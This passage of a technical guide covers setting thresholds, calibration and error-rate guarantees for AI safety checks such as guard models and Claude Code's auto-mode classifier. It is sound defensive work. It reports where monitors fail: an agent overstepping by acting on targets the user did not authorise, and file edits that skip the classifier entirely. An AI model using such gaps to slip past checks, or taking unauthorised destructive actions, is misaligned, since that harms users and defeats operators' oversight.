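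A test is worth running only if its result could change what the company does. Suppose a skill has a 6.5% probability of harm. If a good reviewer finds nothing wrong, the probability falls to 0.7%, which is below the 2% threshold, so the company should release the skill. If a weak reviewer finds nothing wrong, the probability falls only to 5.8% and the company should still block the skill, so the weak review is not worth running.

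Yu and colleagues simulated the effect of poor reviewers. A model predicted on which days the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon, and they set penalties of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With reviewers who were right 70% of the time, their system incurred an average penalty of 1.563 per day, even though its rule allowed for the reviewers' mistakes. An automatic threshold adjusted for the penalties, with no reviewers, averaged 0.596. The simulated reviewers were equally accurate on every case, but real reviewers probably do worst on the hard cases they receive through a middle verdict.

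The catch rate can also depend on the thresholds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as an agent's guard escalates more actions. Lowering the threshold then sends the reviewer more work and makes each review less reliable, so the operator has to recalculate with the catch rate it expects at the new workload.

### Equal and unequal errors

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow analysed when a classifier should decline to decide, for the case where every error costs the same. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes his rule as deciding only when p is below c or above 1 − c, where an error costs 1 and declining costs c. With c at 0.2, the classifier declines when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. The two thresholds above reduce to Chow's if L and B are both 1 and the reviewer never errs.

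Chow also showed how many errors each additional refusal prevents. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve of errors against refusals equals the rejection threshold. Refusing another 100 cases prevents about 20 errors at a threshold of 0.2, but only about 2 at 0.02. As the threshold falls, preventing each further error therefore takes more refusals.

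Different errors in a safety check rarely do equal harm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the threshold for any table of costs with two outcomes and two actions. The formula B/(L + B) is the case in which correct decisions have zero cost. Elkan points out that refusing a large credit card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate. Similarly, the company without reviewers should block a skill that is 97% likely to be harmless, because letting a harmful one through does 50 times as much damage as a wrongful block.

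Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. One set of loan data assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. These costs still give the right threshold, because the threshold depends only on how much the two actions differ for each kind of customer. But the totals are misleading if read as changes in the bank's money. The company's totals need the same care, because they count losses compared with a perfect check.

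Counting a loss twice changes the threshold. If the company entered 1,000 as the cost of allowing a harmful skill and another 1,000 as the benefit of blocking it, the single threshold would halve to about 1%.

### When the loss changes or nobody knows it

Suppose the company runs skills in a sandbox, without network access or stored passwords, and this cuts L from 1,000 to 100. The table shows the thresholds for this and other losses, with the company's other costs and its good reviewers unchanged.

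| Loss L | Review above | Block above | Block above, if no reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 58.6% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.33% | 14.3% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.033% | 1.7% | 0.20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00033% | 0.017% | 0.0020% |

With the sandbox, the 120 highest-scoring skills no longer need blocking. Half of them are harmful, which is below the new upper threshold of 58.6%, so having someone review them and release the harmless ones now has a lower expected loss than blocking them all.

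The company could also use a sandbox instead of a reviewer. A sandbox that prevents 90% of the damage leaves the same expected loss from harmful skills as a reviewer who catches 90% of them, so the choice depends on how each affects harmless skills. Reviewing a harmless skill adds about 3 units of expected loss, 2 for the reviewer's time and 1 for the risk of a wrongful block. The sandbox is better if its restrictions add less than that for the skill's user. This might be true of a skill that formats text, but probably not of one that has to fetch web pages.

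Operators seldom know L precisely, but they can calculate which values would change the verdict. For the 465 skills with a 6.5% probability of harm, review is the cheapest verdict for any L between about 50 and 2,400. The true loss could therefore be more than twice the company's estimate of 1,000, or as little as a twentieth of it, without changing the verdict. For the 9,415 clean skills, allowing is cheapest until L reaches about 3,100. The company therefore most needs to consider whether a harmful skill might cost three times its estimate.

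If L were 10,000, the company should review every clean skill, which would take about 1,570 hours a month, and block the other two groups. If L were a million, it should block the clean skills too. It could then release a skill without review only if the probability of harm were below about 1 in 300,000. Confirming that would take hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, so thresholds help little in practice when losses are this large. The company would do better to limit the damage a skill can do or find evidence that separates the clean skills further.

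An operator can also set thresholds without estimating the loss. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead limits how often a classifier may decline to decide, and many operators limit one of the error rates, which the next section covers. Such limits still imply how bad one error is relative to the other. If the company without reviewers blocks everything above 1%, it is acting as though allowing a harmful skill were 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

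The loss can also grow while an agent works, because later actions build on an earlier mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this, assuming a reviewer who makes no mistakes. If errors don't spread, the operator should review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, some review is worthwhile even when the expected harm is below that cost. In the paper's example, the operator should review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm is a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when it is 80% of that cost. The model determines how many actions to review but not which ones. A check that ranked actions by risk would prevent more harm with the same number of reviews.

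### Turning a score into a probability

All these formulas need p, the probability that a skill is harmful, but most checks return a score, which must first be converted to a probability. Suppose a skill scores 0.8 out of 1, and the company finds that 26 of 400 earlier skills with scores of about 0.8 were harmful. The probability is then 6.5%, which is below the upper threshold of 14.3%, so the skill should go to a reviewer. Reading the score itself as a probability of 80% would have put the skill far above that threshold.

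The simplest form of calibration is to look up the share of harmful items at each score. With less data, an operator can fit a curve instead. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from score to probability, isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps, and temperature scaling makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor. All these methods need labelled items that resemble the traffic the check will handle.

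A guard model is a language model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, and its probability comes from how strongly it favours one label over the other. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They left out moderation services such as OpenAI's because those services' scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

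The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, evaluators group predictions by their stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right, and average the gaps. Liu and colleagues found that even the best models had average calibration errors of 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on replies. Most were overconfident. On prompts written to evade safeguards, the model WildGuard still classified well, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

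Newer models do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 8.75% for its guard and 13.84% for the established Qwen3Guard. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) has an error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduces to 1.5%.

Even 1.5% may not be good enough here, because the company's lower threshold is 0.33%. A check could be wrong by several times that amount on low-risk skills and still have an excellent average error. If the measure uses ten groups of equal width, every skill with a probability of harm below 10% falls into the same group, so the measure can't show whether the check distinguishes 0.2% from 2%. An operator needs to test calibration near its own thresholds, with enough labelled items there to see the difference.

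Those items were scarce in the river study. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to estimate when the first was wrong, and it ranked likely errors slightly better than the first model's own confidence did. But with perfect reviewers, using the second model cost 0.567 per day, compared with 0.416 for applying Chow's rule to the first model's confidence. The rule called for a review whenever a day predicted to be safe had more than a 1% chance of being too warm, and the second model had only 1,195 training days to learn such small risks from. The second model sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% under Chow's rule.

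Moving a threshold between zero and one changes hardly any verdicts when almost all of the scores are at those two values. Na found that this was true of 99.8% of the scores from a guard that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. When Na limited the guard to a 1% false-alarm rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

A calibrated score also has to stay calibrated when the material changes. *UniGuard* (2026) tested guards that decide only when their confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on development data. On unfamiliar kinds of input, the version without the paper's calibration training looked accurate on the cases it decided, but these were a small set of easy ones, and it would have referred most of the rest to reviewers.

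### Moving the cut-off when the base rate moves

A check calibrated on evenly split data reports probabilities that are too high when harmful items are rare. Lek and colleagues trained their guard on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and the formula that turns its score into a probability assumes both kinds are equally common. If only 1% of items are harmful, an item to which such a check assigns a 50% probability of harm actually has about a 1% chance of being harmful.

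Elkan gives the correction for a new base rate, which in odds is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm at the new base rate / odds of harm at the old one)

The odds of harm are 1 to 1 at an even split and 1 to 99 at a base rate of 1%, so the company divides the odds its check reports by 99. To find the reported figure that corresponds to one of its thresholds, it multiplies the threshold's odds by 99. The upper threshold of 14.3% is odds of 1 to 6, which become 16.5 to 1, or 94%.

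The thresholds for the real probability stay at 0.33% and 14.3% because the costs haven't changed. The table shows the matching cut-offs on the check's own scale for the base rates used in the first section.

| Base rate | Review above a reported | Block above a reported | Block above, if no reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 68% | 99% | 93% |
| 1% | 25% | 94% | 66% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 40% | 7.4% |

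If someone floods the marketplace with malicious skills, so that the base rate rises from 1% to 20%, the company should start blocking at a reported probability of 40% instead of 94%. If it keeps the old cut-offs, it will allow skills that it should now review and review skills that it should now block.

The correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful skills has changed, and that harmful and harmless skills each still get the same spread of scores as before. This might hold if the change comes from many copies of a known attack, but it would not hold for a new attack designed to score low. The company would then have to recalibrate with examples of the new attack.

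### The probability that the decision is right

Some systems estimate the probability that a check's decision is correct, which is easily confused with the probability of harm, p. The two are the same when the check flags an item, but when it allows one, the probability that the decision is correct is 1 − p. If a decision to allow a skill is 95% likely to be correct, there is a 5% chance of harm and the company should send the skill for review, whereas a decision to block that is 95% likely to be correct needs no review.

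The company should therefore accept a decision to allow a skill only if the decision is at least 99.67% likely to be right, but accept a decision to block one if it is at least 14.3% likely to be right. Using the same cut-off for both would either let through too much harm or send reviewers skills that the company should simply block.

A single cut-off makes sense when every error costs the same. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show that an agent should then act without escalating to a person only if its chance of being right is above 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as escalating, the cut-off is 75%. They also prove that the average cost rises when an agent consistently over- or underestimates its own accuracy.

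Language models don't apply this cut-off unprompted. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a comment was toxic, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 65% of the time. Telling it that an error cost four times as much as escalating raised this to 76%, and also letting it reason for longer raised it to 87%. An operator should measure a model's cut-off before letting it decide when to escalate.

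Some AI services promise customers that no employee will look at their messages, so the operator can see what a guardrail decided but can't check whether it was right. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) uses separate models to estimate, from the message and the guardrail's decision, whether the decision is correct. The researchers trained these models on public labelled data and tested them on three guardrails and 13 datasets, holding out each dataset in turn.

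The result curves show how the error rate among accepted decisions changes as an operator accepts more of a guardrail's decisions, starting with those most likely to be right. Accepting every decision gave error rates between 33% and 44%, depending on the guardrail. With the best correctness model for each guardrail, an operator who tolerates 10% errors could accept between 24% and 36% of decisions, and one who tolerates 15% could accept between 37.5% and 52%. The rest would need a stronger check. Na's calibrated guard started from a much lower error rate of 17.2%, and referring the least confident half of its cases cut the error rate among the rest to 5.5%.

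CorrectGuard's scores are much better for sorting decisions than for estimating probabilities. The smallest average calibration error for any pairing was 20.6%, so an operator can't use the scores as probabilities in the cost formulas. Faulkner and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off from measured curves instead. That works only to the extent that the labelled data resemble the real traffic, and the operators who need CorrectGuard have no labels from their own traffic to check the resemblance.

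The curves also give every error the same weight. Under the company's costs, 100 errors among the accepted decisions cost 100,000 units if all are misses and 2,000 if all are false alarms. Averaged across the datasets, the guardrails in the study missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless ones, so a 10% error rate could include many misses. An operator with labelled data can instead plot the average cost of the accepted decisions and add the cost of reviewing the rest.

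## Measuring error rates and choosing the operating point

The cost formulas give the probabilities at which the verdicts should change, but not how many skills the check would get wrong at each threshold. To measure that, the company has to run the check on skills it already knows to be harmless or harmful.

### Collecting the test items

False alarms are easier to measure than misses, because nearly all submissions are harmless. The company can run the check on a month of real submissions and have someone read what it flags. The reading matters because some of the flags will be right. If the company counted all 585 flagged skills as false alarms, it would report a rate of 5.9% instead of 5%. Real submissions also include unusual but legitimate ones that trigger a check, such as antivirus scanners, which are hard to invent.

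The same month's results are a poor guide to misses, because the 10 harmful skills the check missed are among the 9,415 it marked clean, which nobody has read. To measure misses, the company needs a separate collection of harmful skills. It can't build this from the check's own catches, since the miss rate on those would be zero. It can use incidents reported by users, collections published by researchers and attacks written by its own staff.

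Anthropic used two sets of cases to measure how often Claude Code's classifier misses harmful actions. One set contains the 52 real oversteps mentioned in the first section, which came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The other contains 1,000 generated attempts to send data out, many of them disguised. The 52 oversteps are the most realistic harmful cases, but they exclude any that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

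Harmless test items should resemble the harmful ones closely enough to show what the check is reacting to. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is a false alarm. Checks that read only the text blocked dangerous commands and their twins alike. The researchers' own system, which runs each command in a sandbox and judges its effects, blocked 1% of the twins.

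People don't always agree on what counts as harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For requests to generate culturally sensitive content, four annotators labelled each item, and items without a clear majority were labelled "sensitive". The researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive replies as harmful. The opposite choice would have changed every model's error rates, so an operator should write down its rule for disputed items before measuring error rates.

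Measuring error rates also requires a rule for tests that return no valid result. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of whether guard models respect what a user has authorised, keeps failed outputs in its totals. One model, PolicyGuard, gave an invalid answer on 67 of 160 inputs, and dropping those would have measured it only on the 93 it answered validly. An operator should count each failure according to what its scheme does with the item when the check fails. A harmful item that crashes the check is a miss if the scheme fails open and allows it, and a harmless one is a false alarm if the scheme fails closed and blocks it.

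### Keeping some items back

The company should split its labelled skills into three parts: one to calibrate the scores, one to choose the threshold and one to measure the error rates it will report. If it used the same skills to choose the threshold and measure the error rates, it would tend to pick a threshold that happened to suit those skills, and the measured rates would be lower than the true ones.

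Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this on a filter for user requests. They chose thresholds at which the filter refused no more than 10% of the harmless prompts in one part of their data. At the same thresholds, it refused 14% of the harmless prompts they had held back. There were only about 100 of these, so the gap could be due to chance, but an operator who had promised a 10% limit would still have exceeded it.

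Random splitting isn't enough if the collection contains near-copies. An attacker may publish one malicious skill under thirty names, and if ten of them land in each part, the company is partly testing on skills it has already used. All the copies should go in the same part. Keeping the newest skills for the final test also helps, because the check will have to handle attacks newer than anything in its data.

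### Sweeping the threshold

Once the company has labelled scores, it can try every threshold without running the check again. The table shows four thresholds for its 10,000 monthly skills without reviewers, using the costs from the previous section (1,000 units for a miss and 20 for a wrongful block).

| Threshold | Harmful skills missed | False alarms | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 40 | 60 | 41,200 |
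| High | 25 | 99 | 26,980 |
| Original | 10 | 495 | 19,900 |
| Low | 3 | 1,485 | 32,700 |

Of the four thresholds, the original one best balances missed harmful skills against false flags. Moving from there to the low threshold would flag 997 more skills, of which 7 (0.7%) are harmful, which is below the 2% at which blocking becomes worthwhile. Moving from the high threshold to the original one adds 411 flags, of which 15 (3.6%) are harmful, so that move is worthwhile.

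Many operators use a threshold of 0.5 without testing others. Tasawong and colleagues found that this can be a poor choice by measuring F1, which combines precision and recall, across a range of thresholds. For two models trained as guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. They also tested Gemma-3-it 27B, a general model, as a guard without extra training. It tended to flag too much, and its F1 hardly changed with the threshold, so adjusting the threshold would achieve little.

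The right cut-off won't be 0.1 for everyone, because F1 doesn't weight errors by how bad they are, and much of the benchmark is split about evenly between safe and harmful items, unlike most real traffic. Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, a cut-off of 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. For the company without reviewers, the right cut-off is a probability of 2%.

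A sweep can also show that a middle verdict won't receive the cases it was meant for. The three guard models that Tasawong and colleagues examined often scored the study's "sensitive" items as clearly safe or clearly harmful, not in the middle as the team had expected. An operator that sends reviewers only the items that score between two thresholds would therefore miss many of the cases on which people disagree.

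An operator whose users write in several languages should test a range of thresholds separately in each language. On a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, OpenAI's moderation model scored 88.0 in English and 78.3 in the Southeast Asian languages on the benchmark's general questions. A threshold chosen on English messages may give quite different error rates in Tamil or Burmese.

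### How uncertain a measured rate is

A rate measured on a few cases could easily have come out differently. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, from a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a measured rate p on n cases, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Claude Code's classifier missed 9 of the 52 real oversteps, or 17%. The formula gives an interval of about 9% to 30% for the true miss rate. The classifier's false-alarm rate was 0.4%, or about 40 of 10,000 actions, with an interval of 0.3% to 0.5%.

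Collecting more harmful cases narrows the interval slowly. An operator needs roughly 220 cases to measure a miss rate of about 17% to within 5 percentage points, and roughly 1,350 to measure it to within 2 points. Operators should publish the counts along with the percentage, as in "9 of 52 (17%)", because readers can't work out the interval from the percentage alone.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but cases in a test set are often related. The 160 inputs in *Same Operation, Different Permission* come from 40 scenarios, each with four versions of what the user has authorised. If a model always got all four versions right or all four wrong, the 160 inputs would give no more information than 40, and the interval should be twice as wide. Treating each scenario as the unit when calculating the interval corrects for this.

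A confidence interval for an error rate doesn't account for differences between the test set and real traffic. Adding more test cases that don't resemble real traffic narrows the interval but doesn't correct for those differences.

### Capping one error rate

An operator who can't quantify the harm of a miss can limit the miss rate instead. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach, which caps one error rate and minimizes the other. With a single check, this means using the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate within the cap, because raising the threshold can only reduce false alarms. An operator comparing several checks would choose the one with the fewest false alarms at the same cap.

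The obvious method, raising the threshold until the miss rate on the test items reaches the cap, has roughly an even chance of exceeding the cap on other items. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method with 1,000 data sets and a cap of 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true error rate below the cap.

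Their solution is to leave a margin. Suppose an operator has n harmful items that played no part in training the check, and picks a threshold that misses m of them. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds a cap α is at most the chance of seeing m or fewer misses in n trials when each trial has a probability α of a miss:

Σ (from i = 0 to m) of C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

An operator can choose a threshold by limiting how many harmful samples the check misses in testing. The limit is the largest number m for which the chance of seeing m or fewer misses would be below a chosen tolerance, such as 5%, if the true miss rate were at the highest acceptable level. For example, an operator that has 200 harmful skills and wants a miss rate of at most 10% can allow 12 misses, or 6% of the sample. This requires a stricter threshold than allowing misses on 10% of the sample, which causes some extra false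 alarms.

A sample must be large enough that zero misses would establish the cap. At a 5% tolerance, this takes at least 59 harmful items for a 5% cap and 29 for a 10% cap. Anthropic's 52 oversteps were therefore too few to establish a 5% cap at that tolerance, even with no misses.

A threshold set by capping the error rate in one class doesn't depend on the base rate, but a threshold that minimises total errors does. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with a 5% cap. When the other class became twice as common, the capped threshold didn't change, but the error-minimising threshold moved and misclassified 25.7% of the class the cap was meant to protect.

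At a fixed miss rate, a safety check lets through more harmful items as the base rate rises. If a check screens 10,000 skills a month and misses 10% of the harmful ones, it misses 10 a month when 1% of skills are harmful and 200 when 20% are. An operator who caps the miss rate should still watch the number of harmful items arriving and lower the cap if that number rises sharply.

Mislabelled items can distort the threshold too. If some skills in the harmful collection are actually harmless, they will usually score low, and the company will lower its threshold to catch them. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the standard method can be needlessly strict when some labels are wrong, and corrects for this using estimates of how often labels are wrong. Checking the lowest-scoring "harmful" items by hand is a simpler first step, because those items determine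 the threshold.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, set out in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), gives a weaker guarantee but needs fewer cases. To limit misses, the operator takes n harmful items and picks the highest threshold at which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next harmful item as a miss. With 200 harmful skills and a limit of 10%, the company can allow 19 misses. The smallest usable sample is 9 harmful items for a 10% limit and 19 for a 5% limit.

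The guarantee is that, on average, the chance of missing the next harmful item is at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this average is over both the new item and the calibration items the operator collects. An operator has only one calibration set, and the threshold set from it may have a higher miss rate than the average. The table compares the three rules for a 10% limit and 200 harmful skills, assuming no two skills have the same score.

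| Rule | Misses allowed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the limit on the sample | 20 | 10.4% | 56% |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | 10.0% | 47% |
| Neyman-Pearson, 5% tolerance | 12 | 6.5% | 3% |

Conformal risk control is suitable if the company sets new thresholds often and cares about the long-run average. If it sets one threshold and tells customers that the miss rate is below 10%, it needs the Neyman-Pearson margin.

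The method can also limit misses as a share of all items instead of harmful ones. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies a similar limit to a language model that can withhold uncertain answers. With 300 calibration problems and a limit of 6.5% wrong answers among all problems, at most 18 wrong answers may pass, and the expected rate is at most 19/301, or 6.3%. According to the paper, the rate on a particular test can still exceed the limit. This version needs far more data when harms are rare. To limit missed harmful skills to 0.1% of all submissions, the company would need at least 999 labelled skills from its real traffic.

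Two of the guarantee's three assumptions concern the loss. It must have an upper bound, which is true of misses, since each item is either missed or not. It must also never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. Misses meet this condition, but precision can rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to losses that can move either way.

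The last assumption, exchangeability, is the hardest to meet. It requires that the calibration items and the new item were equally likely to arrive in any order. An attacker who studies the check and designs a skill to score low breaks this assumption, and nothing in the formula's output shows it. Ordinary changes, such as a new kind of skill becoming popular, also break it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the method to data that drift, but an operator still has to know something about how the new items differ from the old ones.

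A scheme with two thresholds needs a different procedure, because the basic method adjusts only one setting. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to limit invented statements and Learn-Then-Test to limit omissions, where it has two settings to choose. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), Learn-Then-Test checks whether each candidate setting can be shown to keep the risk below the limit, and allows for the number of settings tried. It gives a high-probability guarantee, like the Neyman-Pearson one, and doesn't need the loss to move in one direction.

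### A second look at flagged items

The second stage of Claude Code's classifier runs only on what the first stage flagged, and its prompt differs only in the final instruction. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

These figures show how much the second stage changes. An action is a false alarm only if both stages flag it wrongly, so the two rates multiply:

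0.085 × 0.047 = 0.004

The second stage therefore upholds about 5% of the first stage's false alarms and releases the other 95%. A harmful action gets through if the first stage misses it, or if the first stage flags it and the second releases it:

0.066 + 0.934 × 0.111 = 0.17

The second stage releases about 11% of the harmful actions that reach it. Even if it released none, the pipeline would still miss 6.6% of all harmful actions, because the first stage allows them. To catch any of these, Anthropic would have to improve the first stage or add a check on what it allows.

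The increase in misses amounts to five or six of the 52 actions, but its exact size is uncertain. The 6.6% rate equals between three and four actions, so it may be an average over several runs. Its interval runs from about 2% to 17%.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful actions are. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are harmful, it removes about 809 false alarms and adds about one miss, so it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic says that a false alarm usually leads to one retry, in which Claude finds another way to do the task. If an agent can delete a production database, one miss could easily be worse than 780 retries, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

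In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treats this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. Changing the threshold probably wouldn't help much either, because the classifier has misread what the user authorised.

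### One classifier, several miss rates

Anthropic and outside researchers have measured the same classifier on very different sets of harmful actions.

| Test set | Harmful actions | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real oversteps at Anthropic | 52 | 17% | 9–30% |
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4–7% |
| Dangerous commands planted for a study of human approvers | 1,053 | 11% | 9–13% |
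| Apollo Research's attacks, before and after changes | not given | 12%, then 7% | not available |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% | 74–87% |

The classifier changed during these months, so not all of the variation comes from the test sets. But the first two rows are from the same evaluation, and their intervals don't overlap. Sending passwords to an unknown address is wrong whatever the user asked for, but deleting a branch may be what the user wanted, so the classifier has to infer what the user meant.

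Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

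The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both the shared and the unseen attacks, so it includes some that Anthropic had been able to work on. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new version would miss about 8% of them, still a clear improvement. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were built to find the classifier's weaknesses and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

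*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but its limits are not, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds other people's jobs. The requests cover four kinds of maintenance work and vary in how specific they are, how many targets they might match and how much damage a mistake would do. For each request, a fixed rule determines which targets the user has authorised. Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 would affect a target the user had not authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 (81%).

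Another language model judged whether each action was safe. A person checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 44, and the researchers say the disagreements don't affect their main findings. They calculated the interval by resampling whole requests, since actions from the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Treating the actions as independent would have given almost the same interval.

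Much of the 81% reflects actions that the classifier never saw.

| Actions | Harmful | Missed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits inside the project, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| Actions the classifier judged | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

When Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them through version control. This makes sense for source code, but less so for a file that controls live jobs or storage. The test put such files inside every project, so it probably overstates how often this happens elsewhere. Deleting stored files, one of the four kinds of work, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate would be 64%.

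The 70.3% is better evidence about the classifier itself. The false-alarm rate in that test was also far higher than the 0.4% on Anthropic's traffic, and a different threshold could not have made both rates worse. The requests were much harder because the test placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. Ji and colleagues say their figures are not directly comparable with the 17% and don't contradict it.

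An operator can combine such results if it knows the rough mix of its own harmful cases. If 90% of them resembled Anthropic's real oversteps and 10% resembled the ambiguous requests, the overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 81%, or about 23%. If the operator doesn't know the mix, it should report a separate miss rate for each kind of harm.

The operator should also name the exact version it tested. In their comparison, Wu and colleagues tested auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their results apply to auto mode's design and not to the product Anthropic's customers use.

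### When a better threshold beats a second look

Claude Code's second stage examines actions that would otherwise be blocked, so it can only release them. A second check on items that would otherwise go through can catch more harm, but it also adds false alarms. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested a scheme of this kind with Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question set by the developer.

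Jev scored 970 requests to a small language model, 720 labelled harmful and 250 labelled harmless. The scheme blocked requests that scored 0.9 or more and let the model answer those that scored below 0.3. For the 79 requests in between (8.1% of the total), Jev read the model's answer and decided whether to release it. The table compares this scheme with simpler ones.

| Scheme | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Answers reviewed, as a share of all requests |
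|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Block at 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Block at 0.9 | 6.5% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Block at 0.9, review from 0.3 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Block at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Block at 0.8, review from 0.6 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

With the blocking threshold fixed at 0.9, the review cut the number of harmful requests answered from 47 to 40 and raised the number of harmless requests refused from 4 to 10. It blocked 7 of the 36 answers to harmful requests that it checked and 6 of the 43 answers to harmless ones, so it was only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. Jev was given the answer without the request. It blocked the answer to a question about staging a massacre for a television show, but released the answer to "Where can I find people to shoot?"

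About three-quarters of the test requests were harmful. If only 1% were, the same rates applied to 10,000 requests would mean about 238 extra refusals of harmless requests to stop one answer to a harmful one. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer of these refusals, because the harmless test prompts were written to sound dangerous. The count of harmful answers is also imprecise, since it includes any answer to a harmful request that wasn't a refusal. One of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model and found that 6 were safe.

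A fair comparison of schemes holds one error rate fixed, as the Neyman-Pearson approach does. When both schemes refused 4% of harmless requests, one with a single threshold of 0.765 answered fewer harmful requests than the original scheme with review. Retuning all the thresholds together put the scheme with review slightly ahead again, but Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose and tested those settings on the same 970 requests. When they tuned both schemes on 60% of the data, the best version of the scheme with review sent nothing to review. On the remaining 40%, both schemes answered 2.8% of the harmful requests and refused 14% of the harmless ones.

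## Combining several scanners into one verdict

Moving one scanner's threshold trades misses against false alarms, and a different scanner often just makes the other kind of mistake. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which pools malicious and harmless skills from 13 public sources, found that models trained to detect malicious skills caught most of them but also flagged many unfamiliar harmless ones. Off-the-shelf scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed far more. Operators therefore often run several scanners and need a rule for turning the results into one verdict. The common rules are:

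- **Any:** block if at least one scanner flags the item.
- **All:** block only if every scanner flags it.
- **Majority:** block if more than half do.
- **Weighted score:** give each scanner's result a number of points and block above a total.
- **Final judge:** let a language model or a person read all the evidence and decide.

### Any scanner or all of them

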